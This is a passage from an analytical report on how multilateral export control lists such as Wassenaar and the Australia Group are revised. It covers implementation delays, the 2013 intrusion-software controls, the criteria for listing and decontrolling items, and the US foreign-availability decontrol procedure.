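Automated peptide synthesisers followed in 2024. These machines join amino acids into chains, and some toxins are such chains. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chembio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024) quotes the US Commerce Department as saying that the machines had become faster and could make longer chains, including proteins of more than 100 amino acids. The department reasoned that, without a control, someone might use them to produce listed toxins for biological weapons. As with Wassenaar's fibre lasers, the quoted justification is based on what the equipment can now do and includes no example of actual misuse.

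The synthesiser entry also shows why these lists tend to grow. A toxin does not become less poisonous with time, and each new way of making it gives members another machine or chemical to consider. Items can also be listed even if they are widely available. The group lists the bacterium that causes tetanus because past weapons programmes acquired it, although it acknowledges in a footnote that the bacterium is "ubiquitous".

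The Australia Group has a political advantage over the other three regimes because Russia is not a member. Its members agreed to add new items in July 2025 and to update the lists again in June 2026. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes the lists as de facto international standards, so these changes also have effects beyond the membership.

The table compares the three procedures with Wassenaar's. The figures for the missile and chemical-biological regimes date from 2014.

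| Regime | Proposals a year | Standing expert body | Time limit on proposals | Typical direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | About 60 to 100 | Experts Group | Three years, then reformulation | Mostly amendments, both tighter and looser |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | About 40 during the 2010–13 review | Technical Experts Group, agreed in 2013 | None known | Amendments and additions, few decontrols |
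| Missile Technology Control Regime | A few to a dozen | None; technical experts meet at the Plenary and sometimes between Plenaries | Two years | Updates to cover new missile and drone technology |
| Australia Group | None to just under a dozen | None; experts meet yearly, with ad hoc advisory bodies | None known | Mostly additions |

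## The delay between a proposal and a rule in force

A change to the Wassenaar list goes through four stages before it binds an exporter. Someone notices that an entry no longer fits the technology, a government drafts a proposal, the members negotiate it in one or more annual rounds, and each member writes the result into its own law. Only the last stage, the implementation lag, has public start and end dates. In the European Union, it has recently taken 11 to 13 months.

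### How the stages add up

Outsiders can only estimate the length of the first stage, because nobody records when a technology outgrows its entry. Wassenaar takes new proposals only once a year, so a problem that arises at a random time waits six months on average for the next deadline, even if a government can draft its proposal overnight. Drafting adds to the wait. Industry wrote the US proposal on flight-control technology, for example, the year before it reached the experts.

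A proposal submitted in mid-February reaches the December Plenary after nine and a half months, and the EU then needs about eleven and a half more to bring the change into force. A proposal that succeeds at the first attempt therefore takes about 21 months. Each year that the experts carry it over adds twelve months, so a proposal that succeeds in its third year, the last that the unwritten rule allows, takes about 45. These figures exclude the time before submission, so even a quick revision takes about two years from noticing a problem to having a rule in force.

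### The implementation lag in dates

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives adoption and publication dates for six updates of the EU list between 2021 and 2025. Five of them put Wassenaar changes into law. Measuring the lag requires matching each of these five with the Wassenaar decisions it put into law.

The change notes for the three most recent EU updates name the Wassenaar list concerned. These notes are the *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2023*, the *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2024* and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. The two oldest updates are harder to date because, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the pandemic prevented a Plenary in 2020 and 2021.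 Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, describes the first as covering the regimes' decisions up to the end of 2020. The European Commission's *2022 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* gives December 2021 as the cut-off for the second. Counting from 31 December of those years gives a minimum delay for each.

The table adds the EU update of November 2026, one British instrument and one American rule. Each delay runs from the last day of the relevant Plenary.

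| Wassenaar decision | National or EU rule | Adopted, announced or laid | Published or due in force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2020 | EU 2022/1 | 20 October 2021 | 6 January 2022 | At least 371 |
| By end of 2021 | EU 2023/66 | 21 October 2022 | 11 January 2023 | At least 376 |
| By end of 2021 | US rule on four technologies | – | 15 August 2022 | At least 227 |
| 1 December 2022 | EU 2023/2616 | 15 September 2023 | 15 December 2023 | 379 |
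| 30 November 2023 | EU 2024/2547 | 5 September 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 343 |
| 5 December 2024 | EU 2025/2003 | 8 September 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 344 |
| 4 December 2025 | EU 2026/2288 | 14 September 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 350 |
| 4 December 2025 | UK SI 2026/1150 | 3 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 362 |

The EU's lag has shortened by about a month since 2023, but it still lasts nearly the whole year between two Plenaries. The 2025 update came into force on 15 November, and the members finished changing the list again on 4 December, so European exporters had an up-to-date list for less than three weeks. Two years earlier they never had one, because the 2022 changes appeared on 15 December 2023, two weeks after the Plenary recorded in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) had adopted the next set.

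A lighter workload does not seem to shorten the delay much. The regimes agreed on relatively few changes in 2022, which the European Commission (2023) attributed to the indirect effects of Russia's war against Ukraine. Yet that batch took the longest of any with an exact date.

In December 2021 Wassenaar members agreed to control two new semiconductor materials (gallium oxide and diamond), software for designing an advanced type of transistor, and technology for a more efficient kind of combustion in gas turbines. The US Bureau of Industry and Security published controls on all four in August 2022, although the one on design software took effect only in October. The EU followed in January 2023. For several months, American exporters needed licences that most of their European competitors did not yet need.

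Governments can move much faster when they act alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a national rule on chip exports, was due to take effect the day it was published, 19 November 2026, followed by a 60-day public comment period. The rule did not implement a Wassenaar decision, so there is no comparable delay to measure.

### What fills the last year

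The EU already uses a shortened procedure. The Commission updates the list by delegated act, a type of regulation it can adopt without the full legislative process, according to *Commission updates EU control list of dual use items*, a law-firm article on Mondaq. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, do not vote on the text but have two months to object.

In the last four updates, most of the delay came before this scrutiny, during the nine months or so when the Commission and national experts were preparing the text. Between 63 and 91 days then passed from adoption or announcement to publication. In 2025 the deadline for objections was 8 November, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), and the regulation appeared six days later.

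Preparation starts quickly. The Austrian Parliament's register entry *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) shows a first working paper dated 25 January, only 52 days after the Plenary, and a Council working party due to meet two days later. A revised paper followed on 16 April, before another meeting on 21 April. The Commission announced the update on 14 September, almost five months later.

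The 2025 timetable was similar. According to the memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the Commission sent the documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June and consulted national experts on 12 June. It adopted the regulation on 8 September, 88 days after the consultation. That year it had also waited until 23 May for every member state to confirm that it accepted extra items on which Wassenaar had not reached consensus.

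Translation takes up part of this time, because the regulation is binding in every official EU language. Even a clarification that changes no limit has to be translated. Most lines in the 2023 change note are marked as editorial, but translators still have to find the right technical term for each one.

The four regimes whose lists the EU merges also meet at different times of the year. The 2024 update combined Wassenaar's December 2023 list with nuclear changes from July of that year, missile changes from early November, and the Australia Group's chemical and biological changes from June and November. The June changes therefore took more than 16 months to enter EU law. The update did not include the missile regime's list of 14 March 2024, although the Commission did not adopt the update until September. That list entered EU law in November 2025, 20 months after its date.

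A single annual text gives exporters one document to check, but an urgent change to one list has to wait for routine changes to the others. The Commission has made at least one exception. In February 2023 it adopted an update that covered only the Australia Group's changes and added four marine toxins, according to a European Commission news item (2023). The group had agreed on the changes in July 2022, and they were in the Official Journal by 25 May 2023. If the Commission had held them for the next general update, they would have appeared almost seven months later.

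The United Kingdom is a useful check on these explanations. Its lag was slightly longer than the EU's, although it legislates for export controls in English and so needs no translation, and its parliamentary stage was short. Ministers laid the regulations on 3 November 2026 and planned to bring them into force on 1 December, according to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

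Like the Commission, the British government bundled its changes. The earlier version of the notice, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), announced the Wassenaar and Australia Group updates together with new controls on emerging technologies, changes to arms-embargo listings and the withdrawal of an old general licence. Translation and scrutiny may require at least a few months, but they can't explain a year's delay in London. More likely, both administrations treat the update as an annual job to finish before the next one arrives.

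### What the delay costs

The cost of waiting depends on how fast the technology moves. If a product's performance doubles every T months and the delay is L months, performance grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If performance doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/18), or about 2.5, during a 24-month delay. If it doubles every nine months, the factor is 2^(24/9), or about 6.3. Halving the doubling time or doubling the delay squares the factor.

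| Delay | Performance doubles every 18 months | Performance doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, roughly the implementation lag | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 24 months, a quick change from start to finish | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 45 months, a proposal agreed in its third year | 5.7 | 32 |

Suppose a government wants to free ordinary commercial equipment and proposes a limit just above the best model on sale. With a two-year delay and an 18-month doubling time, the best model on sale when the rule takes effect will be 2.5 times as powerful as the best one at the time of the proposal, so it will still need a licence. The obvious remedy is to set the limit 2.5 times higher, with extra margin to last until the next revision. But other delegations must then agree to free products that do not exist yet, and if progress slows, the limit will free more equipment than anyone intended.

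For a new control, the same factor shows how far uncontrolled exports can advance before the rule applies. This is the more serious problem, because a government can't recall equipment that has already left the country. An outdated limit delays exporters and loses them sales, but officials can still approve the licences. Governments have good reason to put new controls into law first and leave relaxations for the annual update, although exporters would then have to follow two changes a year.

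The formula assumes steady exponential growth, which fits computers much better than most other items on the list. Delay still matters in fields that change more slowly. In December 2022 Wassenaar raised one power limit for lasers from 50 to 80 watts. A European company with a 60-watt laser that met the entry's other conditions still needed a licence for another year, although every member had agreed to the higher limit.

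### The intrusion-software entry

The longest delay on record for a prominent Wassenaar entry concerns hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records that on 4 December 2013 the Plenary approved a new definition and three entries on "intrusion software". Entry 4.A.5 covered equipment, 4.D.4 software and 4.E.1.c technology. Governments wanted to restrict the sale of commercial spyware to states that used it against journalists and dissidents.

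The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to escape detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. The entries controlled the systems that create, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

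Security researchers soon pointed out that this also described much of their own work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product often writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove that an attacker could use the flaw. The researcher sends the exploit and an explanation to the manufacturer, which may be in another country. An explanation of how to get past a device's protections could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might then need an export licence to warn a company about a flaw in its product, and attackers could use the flaw while the application was pending.

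The EU put the entries into law at the end of 2014, about 13 months after the Plenary. The United States left them out of its general update that year and published a separate proposal on 20 May 2015, with 60 days for comments. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. The proposal drew more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, some just to let its engineers in different countries discuss a flaw.

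The Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the proposal. Rewriting the American rule could not fully solve the problem, which came from the text all the members had agreed to, so in early 2016 the US government decided to seek to renegotiate the entries at Wassenaar. The members did not settle the matter at that year's Plenary.

In December 2017, the members amended the technology controls to exclude "vulnerability disclosure", reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, and "cyber incident response", exchanging information needed to deal with an attack. They also replaced the broad phrase about operating or communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control". The exemption has lasted, and the EU's 2024 change note records only an editorial change to the definition of vulnerability disclosure.

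The United States had no rule until the bureau published one on 21 October 2021. The bureau postponed its start from January to 7 March 2022 and issued a final version that May. The rule included a new licence exception that let companies send most of these items to most destinations without applying for a licence. It took effect more than eight years after the original decision and more than four years after the amendment.

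### Does slowness prevent mistakes?

Defenders of a slow process argue that it gives exporters stable rules and officials time to catch errors. The stability argument has some force. AEB advises companies to check the changes against their product records after each update, and a company with thousands of products could hardly do that every month. But these companies benefit from a predictable date and some warning, and an annual update in April would be just as predictable as one in November.

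On its face, the intrusion-software case seems to show that delay limits the harm from errors and gives members time to correct them. Because the United States delayed, its researchers never had to work under the 2013 text, and its objections led to a better entry for everyone. If all the members had put the text into law within weeks, more researchers would have faced the problem, and the United States would have had less reason to reopen the negotiations.

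The American public comment period exposed the mistake. It brought out the objections in 60 days because the people who would have to follow the rule could read a draft and say what it would do to them. The experts had negotiated the entries in confidence through an annual round without seeing how badly they fitted the daily work of security research, and the EU did not hold the text back during its 13 months of implementation. Publishing draft entries before the Plenary might have brought out the same objections years earlier, but with less of the confidentiality that lets delegations bargain freely.

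The slow process also prolonged the error. Correcting a Wassenaar entry requires the same consensus and follows the same annual calendar as adopting one, so the amendment took four years. In the meantime, states that had promptly implemented the first version had to apply it. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where participants demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, because licences were difficult to get. The second half of the American delay is even harder to defend as caution, because the members had already corrected the text by then.

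Translation errors in the EU list can also take years to correct. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... correcting certain language versions* (2026), adopted in June 2026, corrects eight language versions. Some of the mistakes dated from the 2025 update and affected the substance of entries on 3D printing and chipmaking equipment. The January 2022 update, which took more than a year to prepare, had also introduced a faulty definition of a nuclear reactor into the Hungarian, Lithuanian, Slovak and Swedish versions, and the error stayed in the law for over four years.

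## The tests for listing an item and the ways of removing control

Negotiators approved the first version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's tests for listing a dual-use item in 1994, during the talks on a successor to CoCom and before the arrangement existed. The Plenary amended the tests in 2004 and 2005. They take up less than a page of the arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), and the arrangement still posts them next to the lists its members agreed in December 2025.

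### The selection criteria

The main test for listing a dual-use item is whether it is a "major or key" element in a state's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. One footnote defines "military capabilities" as items on the arrangement's munitions list, so a government that wants to control a machine tool should be able to identify the weapons or military equipment the tool helps to make. Another defines "use" to include installation, maintenance, repair and overhaul, so equipment that only keeps a weapon in service can qualify.

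Members should also evaluate the item against four other criteria:

- **Foreign availability.** If buyers can get the item from states outside the arrangement, a licence requirement may cost exporters sales without keeping the item from anyone.
- **Controllability.** Governments must be able to control the export effectively, which is harder for a file sent by email than for a large machine.
- **Clear specification.** Drafters must be able to describe the item clearly and objectively. The proposal form has no separate question on this, so the proposed text has to show it.
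- **Control by another regime.** An item on another regime's list should not normally go on Wassenaar's as well, unless members need wider coverage or have different concerns.

None of the criteria concerns how many civilians use the item. Every dual-use item has civil uses by definition, so evidence that a company's customers are mostly civilian does not show that the item fails any of the criteria.

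### Arguing that an item no longer qualifies

A state that wants an item released has to choose which of these tests to argue from. Loss of military significance is formally the stronger ground, because an item that is no longer a major or key element of any military capability falls outside the list's defined purpose. An item that foreign suppliers sell freely still falls within that purpose, and members only have to take its availability into account. Foreign availability may be easier to prove, however, since a company can collect its competitors' catalogues but seldom knows what armed forces need.

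The criteria have no weights and no numerical cut-offs, such as a number of foreign suppliers, a market share or a period of years after which members should release an item. Two delegations could agree that several outside firms make an equally good sensor and still disagree on whether to decontrol it. A delegation that objects doesn't have to name the criterion it thinks the item still meets.

Some of this looseness is sensible, since a rule based on market share might suit computers but would make little sense for explosives. However, it also means delegates can use the criteria only as a common set of arguments. They decide the outcome by consensus, and a company can't work out from the criteria when its product will be decontrolled.

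A company's argument for removing a control can fail, as it did in a recent case involving the US munitions list, a national list with its own tests. Kongsberg Discovery, a Norwegian maker of uncrewed underwater vehicles, told the State Department that the list's weight and performance thresholds for such vehicles were too low and that the company's vehicles had mainly civil uses. The department declined to remove the control, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC to Finalize USML Changes, Create Underwater Drone License Exemption* (2025).

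It did, however, exempt some of the vehicles from licensing because of their civil uses, while keeping them on the list. In the Federal Register (2025), the department reasoned that these vehicles gave a critical military or intelligence advantage but also suited scientific research and certain commercial work very well. The same rule removed several other items from the list altogether, including lead-free birdshot and systems that protect satellite navigation receivers from jamming.

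### Stricter tests for the higher tiers

Items on the Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists have already met the general test. To be on the Sensitive List, an item must be a key element of advanced military capabilities, not just a major one. Materials and components in general commercial use should not be on this list. This exclusion is the closest the criteria come to a test of civil use. The Very Sensitive List includes only items that are already on the Sensitive List.

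Members set the limits for both lists case by case. A footnote to each set of criteria also lets them, in special circumstances, give a controlled item extra scrutiny even if it does not meet the test, but no footnote lets them leave out an item that meets it.

The arrangement's non-binding licensing guidelines differ by tier. For very sensitive items, they recommend that governments decide each licence individually, after their agencies have consulted each other. Officials may also require a promise that the buyer will not re-export the item without permission. For basic and sensitive items, governments may issue general licences, which can allow unlimited quantities to be exported to a named group of countries. Under these guidelines, an exporter gains more when an item moves from the Very Sensitive List to the Sensitive List than when it moves from the Sensitive List to the basic list.

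### Ways of removing or easing control

**Deleting an entry** is the most complete way to remove control. The Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary chair's statement on the December 2025 deletions described the temperature sensors and the underwater vision and light systems as "now deemed to have no military significance". Military significance is the main test, so the members did not need to argue about foreign suppliers. The statement does not explain whether armed forces had switched to better equipment or had never needed these items much.

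EU exporters waited almost a year for the benefit, until the list update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB.

Deleting an entry does not always decontrol the items it covered. In 2018 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement deleted entry 8.A.1.d, on submersible vehicles, but they also rewrote the neighbouring entry, 8.A.1.c. According to the summary of changes published that December, they removed the word "tethered" from the Sensitive List's version of 8.A.1.c and added uncrewed submersibles to the Very Sensitive List under the new number. They appear to have merged the two entries and kept most of the vehicles under control.

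**Relaxing a limit** removes control from the less capable products under an entry and keeps it on the rest. In December 2021 members raised a power limit for one class of semiconductor lasers from 15 to 25 watts, so that entry no longer covered a 20-watt laser. Members can agree on this more easily than on a deletion because they only have to accept that the limit was too low, not that the lasers have lost their military value. For some items, relaxing a limit means lowering the number. Machine-tool accuracy is measured in micrometres of error, so a lower limit covers only the more accurate machines.

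**Adding an exclusion note** exempts a defined group of products without changing the entry or its limits. The 2018 changes added such a note to the main encryption entry for items specially designed for a "connected civil industry application", such as networked industrial equipment. The sponsor has to show only that the excluded group is harmless. The drafting is harder, because a loose description would also free other encryption products from control.

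**Moving an item to a lower tier** reduces scrutiny, but the item still needs a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2015 Lists* records that members lowered an accuracy limit in several Sensitive List entries on machine-tool software and technology from 1.1 to 0.9 micrometres. Software and technology for machines with accuracy figures between the two limits left the Sensitive List. The summary calls the change "consequential", meaning that it followed from a change elsewhere, so some of these items may also have left the basic list. When members change the main limit and the tier limit together, it is hard to tell whether an item moved to a lower tier or was released from control.

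**Letting an entry lapse** requires members to set an end date in advance, in what Wassenaar calls a validity note. In December 2021, they attached a three-year validity note to the new entry on pressure-gain combustion, a more efficient combustion technology for gas turbines. A fixed term suits a technology whose military value is still uncertain, because members have to review it once they know more.

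But a control with an end date does not always expire. In the same round, the members modified entry 9.B.1.c, on production equipment in the aerospace category, and removed its validity note, which made the temporary control open-ended.

A released item can still need a licence. Under an understanding Wassenaar's members adopted in 2003, governments should require one for an unlisted dual-use item if they tell the exporter that the item may be for military use in a country under a binding UN arms embargo.

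### A count of the changes agreed in 2021

The count below uses the summary of changes that the Wassenaar Arrangement published on 22 December 2021 to check whether a year's revisions tightened or loosened controls. It covers the nine categories of the dual-use list. A new entry, a stricter limit or wording that covers more goods counts as tightening, while a deletion or a more generous limit counts as loosening. Rewording with no obvious effect on which products need a licence counts as clarification, and a change counts as editorial if the summary labels it that way.

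The summary has 33 lines for these categories. In three cases, members narrowed a frequency range and added a new sub-entry beside it, which the summary lists on two lines. Counting each of these pairs as one change leaves 30 changes.

| Type of change | Number | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening | 8 | Two explosives; sub-orbital craft; combustion technology; chip-design software; four lines on semiconductor materials and other electronics technology |
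| Loosening | 4 | Deleted sub-entries on lubricants and metal-working technology; higher limits for computers and lasers |
| Clarification | 5 | Mostly small changes of wording, such as "designed" for "used" |
| Editorial | 9 | Spelling, hyphens, missing words and one corrected figure |
| Direction unclear | 4 | Three split frequency ranges; the modified entry 9.B.1.c |

Nearly a third of the changes were editorial. Of the rest, eight tightened controls, four loosened them, and four were unclear. The final count could therefore range from eight tightenings and eight relaxations to twelve tightenings and four relaxations. In each of the three pairs, the old sub-entry used to extend to 90 gigahertz and now stops at 75, and a new sub-entry appears next to it. The summary does not give the new sub-entry's other limits, which determine whether the top of the range became easier or harder to export.

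Five of the eight tightening lines are in the electronics category, and most of these concern gallium oxide and diamond, which the members probably negotiated together. Counting by subject instead of by line gives about five tightenings and four relaxations.

A line count also gives every change equal weight. In 2021 the members raised the computer limit from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops. That could affect far more trade than adding two explosives to a list, but each change takes up one line. Some classifications are also debatable. Removing "films of" before "diamond" in one technology entry appears to widen the entry, and the count includes it as tightening, but another reader might call it a clarification.

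The year was unusual. Its changes may come from more than one round of proposals, because the summary compares the new list with a combined list for 2019 and 2020. They also date from just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, after which agreement became harder to reach. The count leaves out the munitions list, where six lines changed. Most of those changes were rewording, and none deleted a controlled item or raised a limit.

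### Do lists grow more easily than they shrink?

The text of the list grew in 2021, when members added ten sub-entries or listed substances and deleted two. In 2018 they added five controls across the same nine categories and deleted three, including the submersible entry that they seem to have merged with its neighbour. These figures exclude lines that are listed as new entries in the 2018 summary but belong to definitions or exclusion notes. One of these, the encryption exclusion, made the text longer but removed products from control.

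A longer list does not necessarily catch more trade. An entry for equipment that nobody makes any more lengthens the list without affecting anyone. A fixed performance limit can catch more products as they improve, without any change in the text. Some of the loosening in the 2021 count may therefore have only kept the scope of control steady.

There are incentives both to decontrol items and to keep them listed. The companies that make an item gain most from its release, know what a licence requirement costs them, and can press their governments to act. The security risk is spread thinly over everyone else. If these were the only pressures, lists would probably shrink quite easily.

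Officials risk more blame for removing a control than for keeping a useless one. If a ministry agrees to decontrol a sensor and investigators later find it in an enemy missile, people can trace the mistake to that decision. If the ministry keeps a useless control, the result is delayed shipments and lost orders at little-known companies. Officials can also tell themselves, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did during their review, that licensing will solve the problem.

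Decontrolling items brings governments little public credit either. When the European Commission announced the update that carried the 2025 Wassenaar decisions, The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) led with newly listed chipmaking and computing equipment. The headline was fair, because the update added many items, including some from outside the regimes' agreed lists. But it left out that the update also decontrolled underwater lights.

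The consensus rule protects the existing text, because a veto can stop an addition as easily as a deletion. The rule is often blamed for keeping old controls on established products, but it also keeps new technologies free to export.

The published record doesn't show how strong the bias is, because it leaves out the proposals that failed. A year with eight tightenings and four relaxations might mean that relaxations are harder to get approved, or only that states proposed fewer of them. The evidence better supports the modest claim that members add entries more often than they delete them, and that officials have reasons of their own to keep a doubtful control.

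More end dates would counter that tendency. If an entry expires unless every member agrees to renew it, the supporters of control have to make their case again, and the item is released if members do nothing. That would suit exporters of ageing products. It would also let a hostile member remove a valuable control by withholding its consent, and restoring the entry would require that member's agreement. While members distrust each other as much as they do now, automatic expiry is safest for controls whose loss would do little harm. A review date that requires members to discuss an entry, but leaves it in force if they can't agree, carries less risk, though it also puts much less pressure on members to remove the control.

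## Foreign availability as a ground for decontrol

The argument for decontrolling an item with foreign suppliers is that the control costs exporters a lot of business but denies buyers very little. Suppose companies in the United States and Taiwan make equally good saws for cutting silicon wafers, and only the American company needs an export licence. If US officials refuse the licence, the American company loses the sale and the buyer orders from Taiwan, with a delay of perhaps a few weeks.

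Wassenaar's published criteria list foreign availability as a factor for members to consider but do not specify how to measure it. The United States has the most detailed written test. The policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), which sets out the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, says that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective.

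### Available, futile or harmless

Arguments about foreign availability often mix up three claims: that an item is available, that controlling it is futile, and that it is harmless.

Foreign availability means that a supplier outside the controlling states can and will sell a comparable product to the buyer in question. Catalogues and sales records can provide much of the evidence for it.

A control's effectiveness depends on how much worse off it leaves the buyer. If a foreign factory makes 50 machines a year and the buyer's armed forces need 5,000, the item is available but the control still works. The control may also have some effect if the foreign machine costs twice as much or comes without spare parts.

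Foreign availability doesn't make an item less harmful, because the harm depends on what people can do with it. An explosive, for example, is equally destructive whether it is sold in one country or ten.

A government can release a harmless item no matter who else sells it. If an item is dangerous but available elsewhere, the government may do better to persuade the other suppliers to control it too, and drop its own control only if they refuse. The US procedure largely follows this logic. The evidence must show that the item is available and the control ineffective, and the president can then object that releasing the item would do harm.

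### Who can make a claim and what the evidence must show

Until the 1970s, US law let officials control an item regardless of its availability elsewhere. Congress changed this in 1977. *The Proposed Export Facilitation Act of 1990*, a 1991 law review note, describes how Congress then made the foreign availability test easier for exporters in several steps. At first the foreign product had to be of "sufficient" quality. Amendments in 1985 changed this to "comparable" quality, which the note describes as more objective and more favourable to exporters.

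The burden of proof also shifted from exporters toward the Commerce Department. Under the 1979 Export Administration Act, an exporter needed reliable evidence beyond its own uncorroborated word. From 1985, the department had to accept an exporter's written claim if reasonable evidence supported it and no reliable evidence contradicted it. According to the note, a 1988 law put the whole burden on the department.

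The rules are in Part 768 of the US export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. They apply only to national security controls, so a successful claim can leave a foreign policy control in place.

Anyone can file a foreign availability claim at any time. A technical advisory committee can certify that an item in its field is available to a "controlled country", meaning a country on a list drawn up mainly with the Soviet bloc in mind. The Secretary of Commerce can also start an assessment without a claim. In every case the evidence must establish four elements.

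| Element | What the evidence must show | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, displays at trade fairs, a foreign company's statement that it can and would sell |
| Foreign source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Manufacturers' names and addresses, lists of components and their origins, patents |
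| Sufficient quantity | Foreign supply is large enough to make the US control ineffective | Production rates, stocks, spare factory capacity, an expert estimate of the country's needs |
| Comparable quality | The product has the characteristics in the control list entry and is similar in function, technical approach, performance and service life | A sample, operating manuals, independent comparisons, statements from users |

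One piece of evidence is rarely enough to establish any of the four. The bureau also asks how far the foreign product depends on US technology and parts. If a friendly country can get an item only under an ally's equivalent export licence, the item does not ordinarily count as available there, because the ally's control is still working.

The quantity test is the hardest for a company to meet, because a "sufficient" quantity for a controlled country is enough to meet its military needs, so that US exports would make no significant difference to its military potential.

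A company that is refused a licence can also ask, within 90 days of the refusal, for approval of that sale alone on grounds of foreign availability. Any approval covers only the items, quantities and countries in the application. The bureau won't let companies use a series of these approvals to supply the quantity that the control is supposed to withhold.

When a claim for general decontrol of a product succeeds, the Secretary must also decontrol similar items whose performance does not exceed that product's, so an exporter doesn't have to prove separately that slower models are available.

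### Deadlines and the president's override

The Secretary must decide a company's claim within four months and publish the result within five. These periods start only when the bureau decides that it has enough evidence to open an assessment, so a company that files a claim with little evidence can wait much longer than four months. The Secretary must decide on a committee's certification within 90 days, but assessments that the department starts itself have no deadline.

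If the Secretary finds that a controlled country can get the item, the State Department proposes the decontrol to US allies. The regulation still gives CoCom, which closed in 1994, up to four months to review the proposal. In the early 1990s, according to Tech Monitor, US law required the government to act alone if CoCom had not reached consensus by then. A finding of availability could therefore lead the United States to decontrol an item that was still on the common list.

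The president can invoke a "national security override" to keep a control despite a positive finding, on the ground that removing the control would harm US security. The override lasts six months, during which the US government must negotiate with the supplying countries to end the availability. The president can extend it by up to 12 months after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. The government must also publish an estimate of the decision's economic impact.

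If talks with the supplier countries succeed, the control stays, but US companies can export the item freely to any country that has agreed to stop supplying it. If the talks fail, the Bureau of Industry and Security must drop the licence requirement for the destinations concerned. Under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, the president can delay decontrol by 18 months at most. After that, the requirement is dropped even if the item is as dangerous as before, because the control is considered futile when buyers can get the item elsewhere.

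### How the procedure worked in the 1980s

*Export Controls* (1988), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, tallies the early foreign availability assessments. The Commerce Department set up its foreign availability programme in 1983, and by July 1987 it had opened 35 assessments and finished nine. Two led to the decontrol of automatic wafer saws and one type of infrared laser detector. In three others, including one on floppy disks, officials decided that the existing rules didn't require a licence, and the remaining four claims failed.

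The nine completed cases took an average of 16 months, against a standard of 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. In March 1987, GAO had already told Congress that the 1985 amendments had not reduced the number of controlled products as intended (*Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act*, 1987).

Gathering evidence took much of the time, because foreign companies keep their production details secret and the office had just 19 staff in May 1987. Disagreement with the Defense Department caused further delay. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings that an item was available and had never opposed a finding that an item was unavailable. The law required Commerce only to consult Defense, but GAO concluded from the delays that Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding that Defense opposed.

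The wafer-saw case shows how long the international stage could take even after a finding of foreign availability. The Commerce Department published its finding on 8 July 1986 and freed sales within the non-communist world six days later. Decontrol for the Soviet bloc came only on 18 March 1987, after CoCom had agreed. US officials spent two of the eight months in between agreeing on the wording of their instructions to the American delegation.

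The pace increased towards the end of 1987. Between September and January the department published decontrols or positive findings on ship propellers, precision grinders, a chemical and machines that attach wires to chips. President Reagan declined to override findings in three disputed cases. One concerned 16-bit microcomputers, which CoCom then decontrolled that October as part of a wider review of computers.

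### The personal-computer decision of 1989

Two years later the same argument arose over a more powerful generation of machines. The IBM AT and its many imitators used Intel's 80286 processor, and US companies needed special licences to sell them even in many non-communist countries. Sales to the Soviet bloc were prohibited.

Secretary of Commerce Robert Mosbacher made a finding of foreign availability on 18 July 1989, after government departments had spent 18 months reviewing the policy. Press reports from the time name no petitioner, but American manufacturers had complained that Asian companies were selling the same technology with few or no restrictions. The Defense Department argued throughout that the restrictions should stay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989). A formal change of policy would have needed the department's approval,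 but the Secretary of Commerce could make a finding of foreign availability alone.

His evidence was that buyers could get comparable computers from 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom. *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*, in Physics Today, lists Taiwan, India, Brazil and China among the suppliers. Commerce also had evidence that factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were assembling such machines. One of its officials told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "silly" to oppose US sales to countries that made the product themselves.

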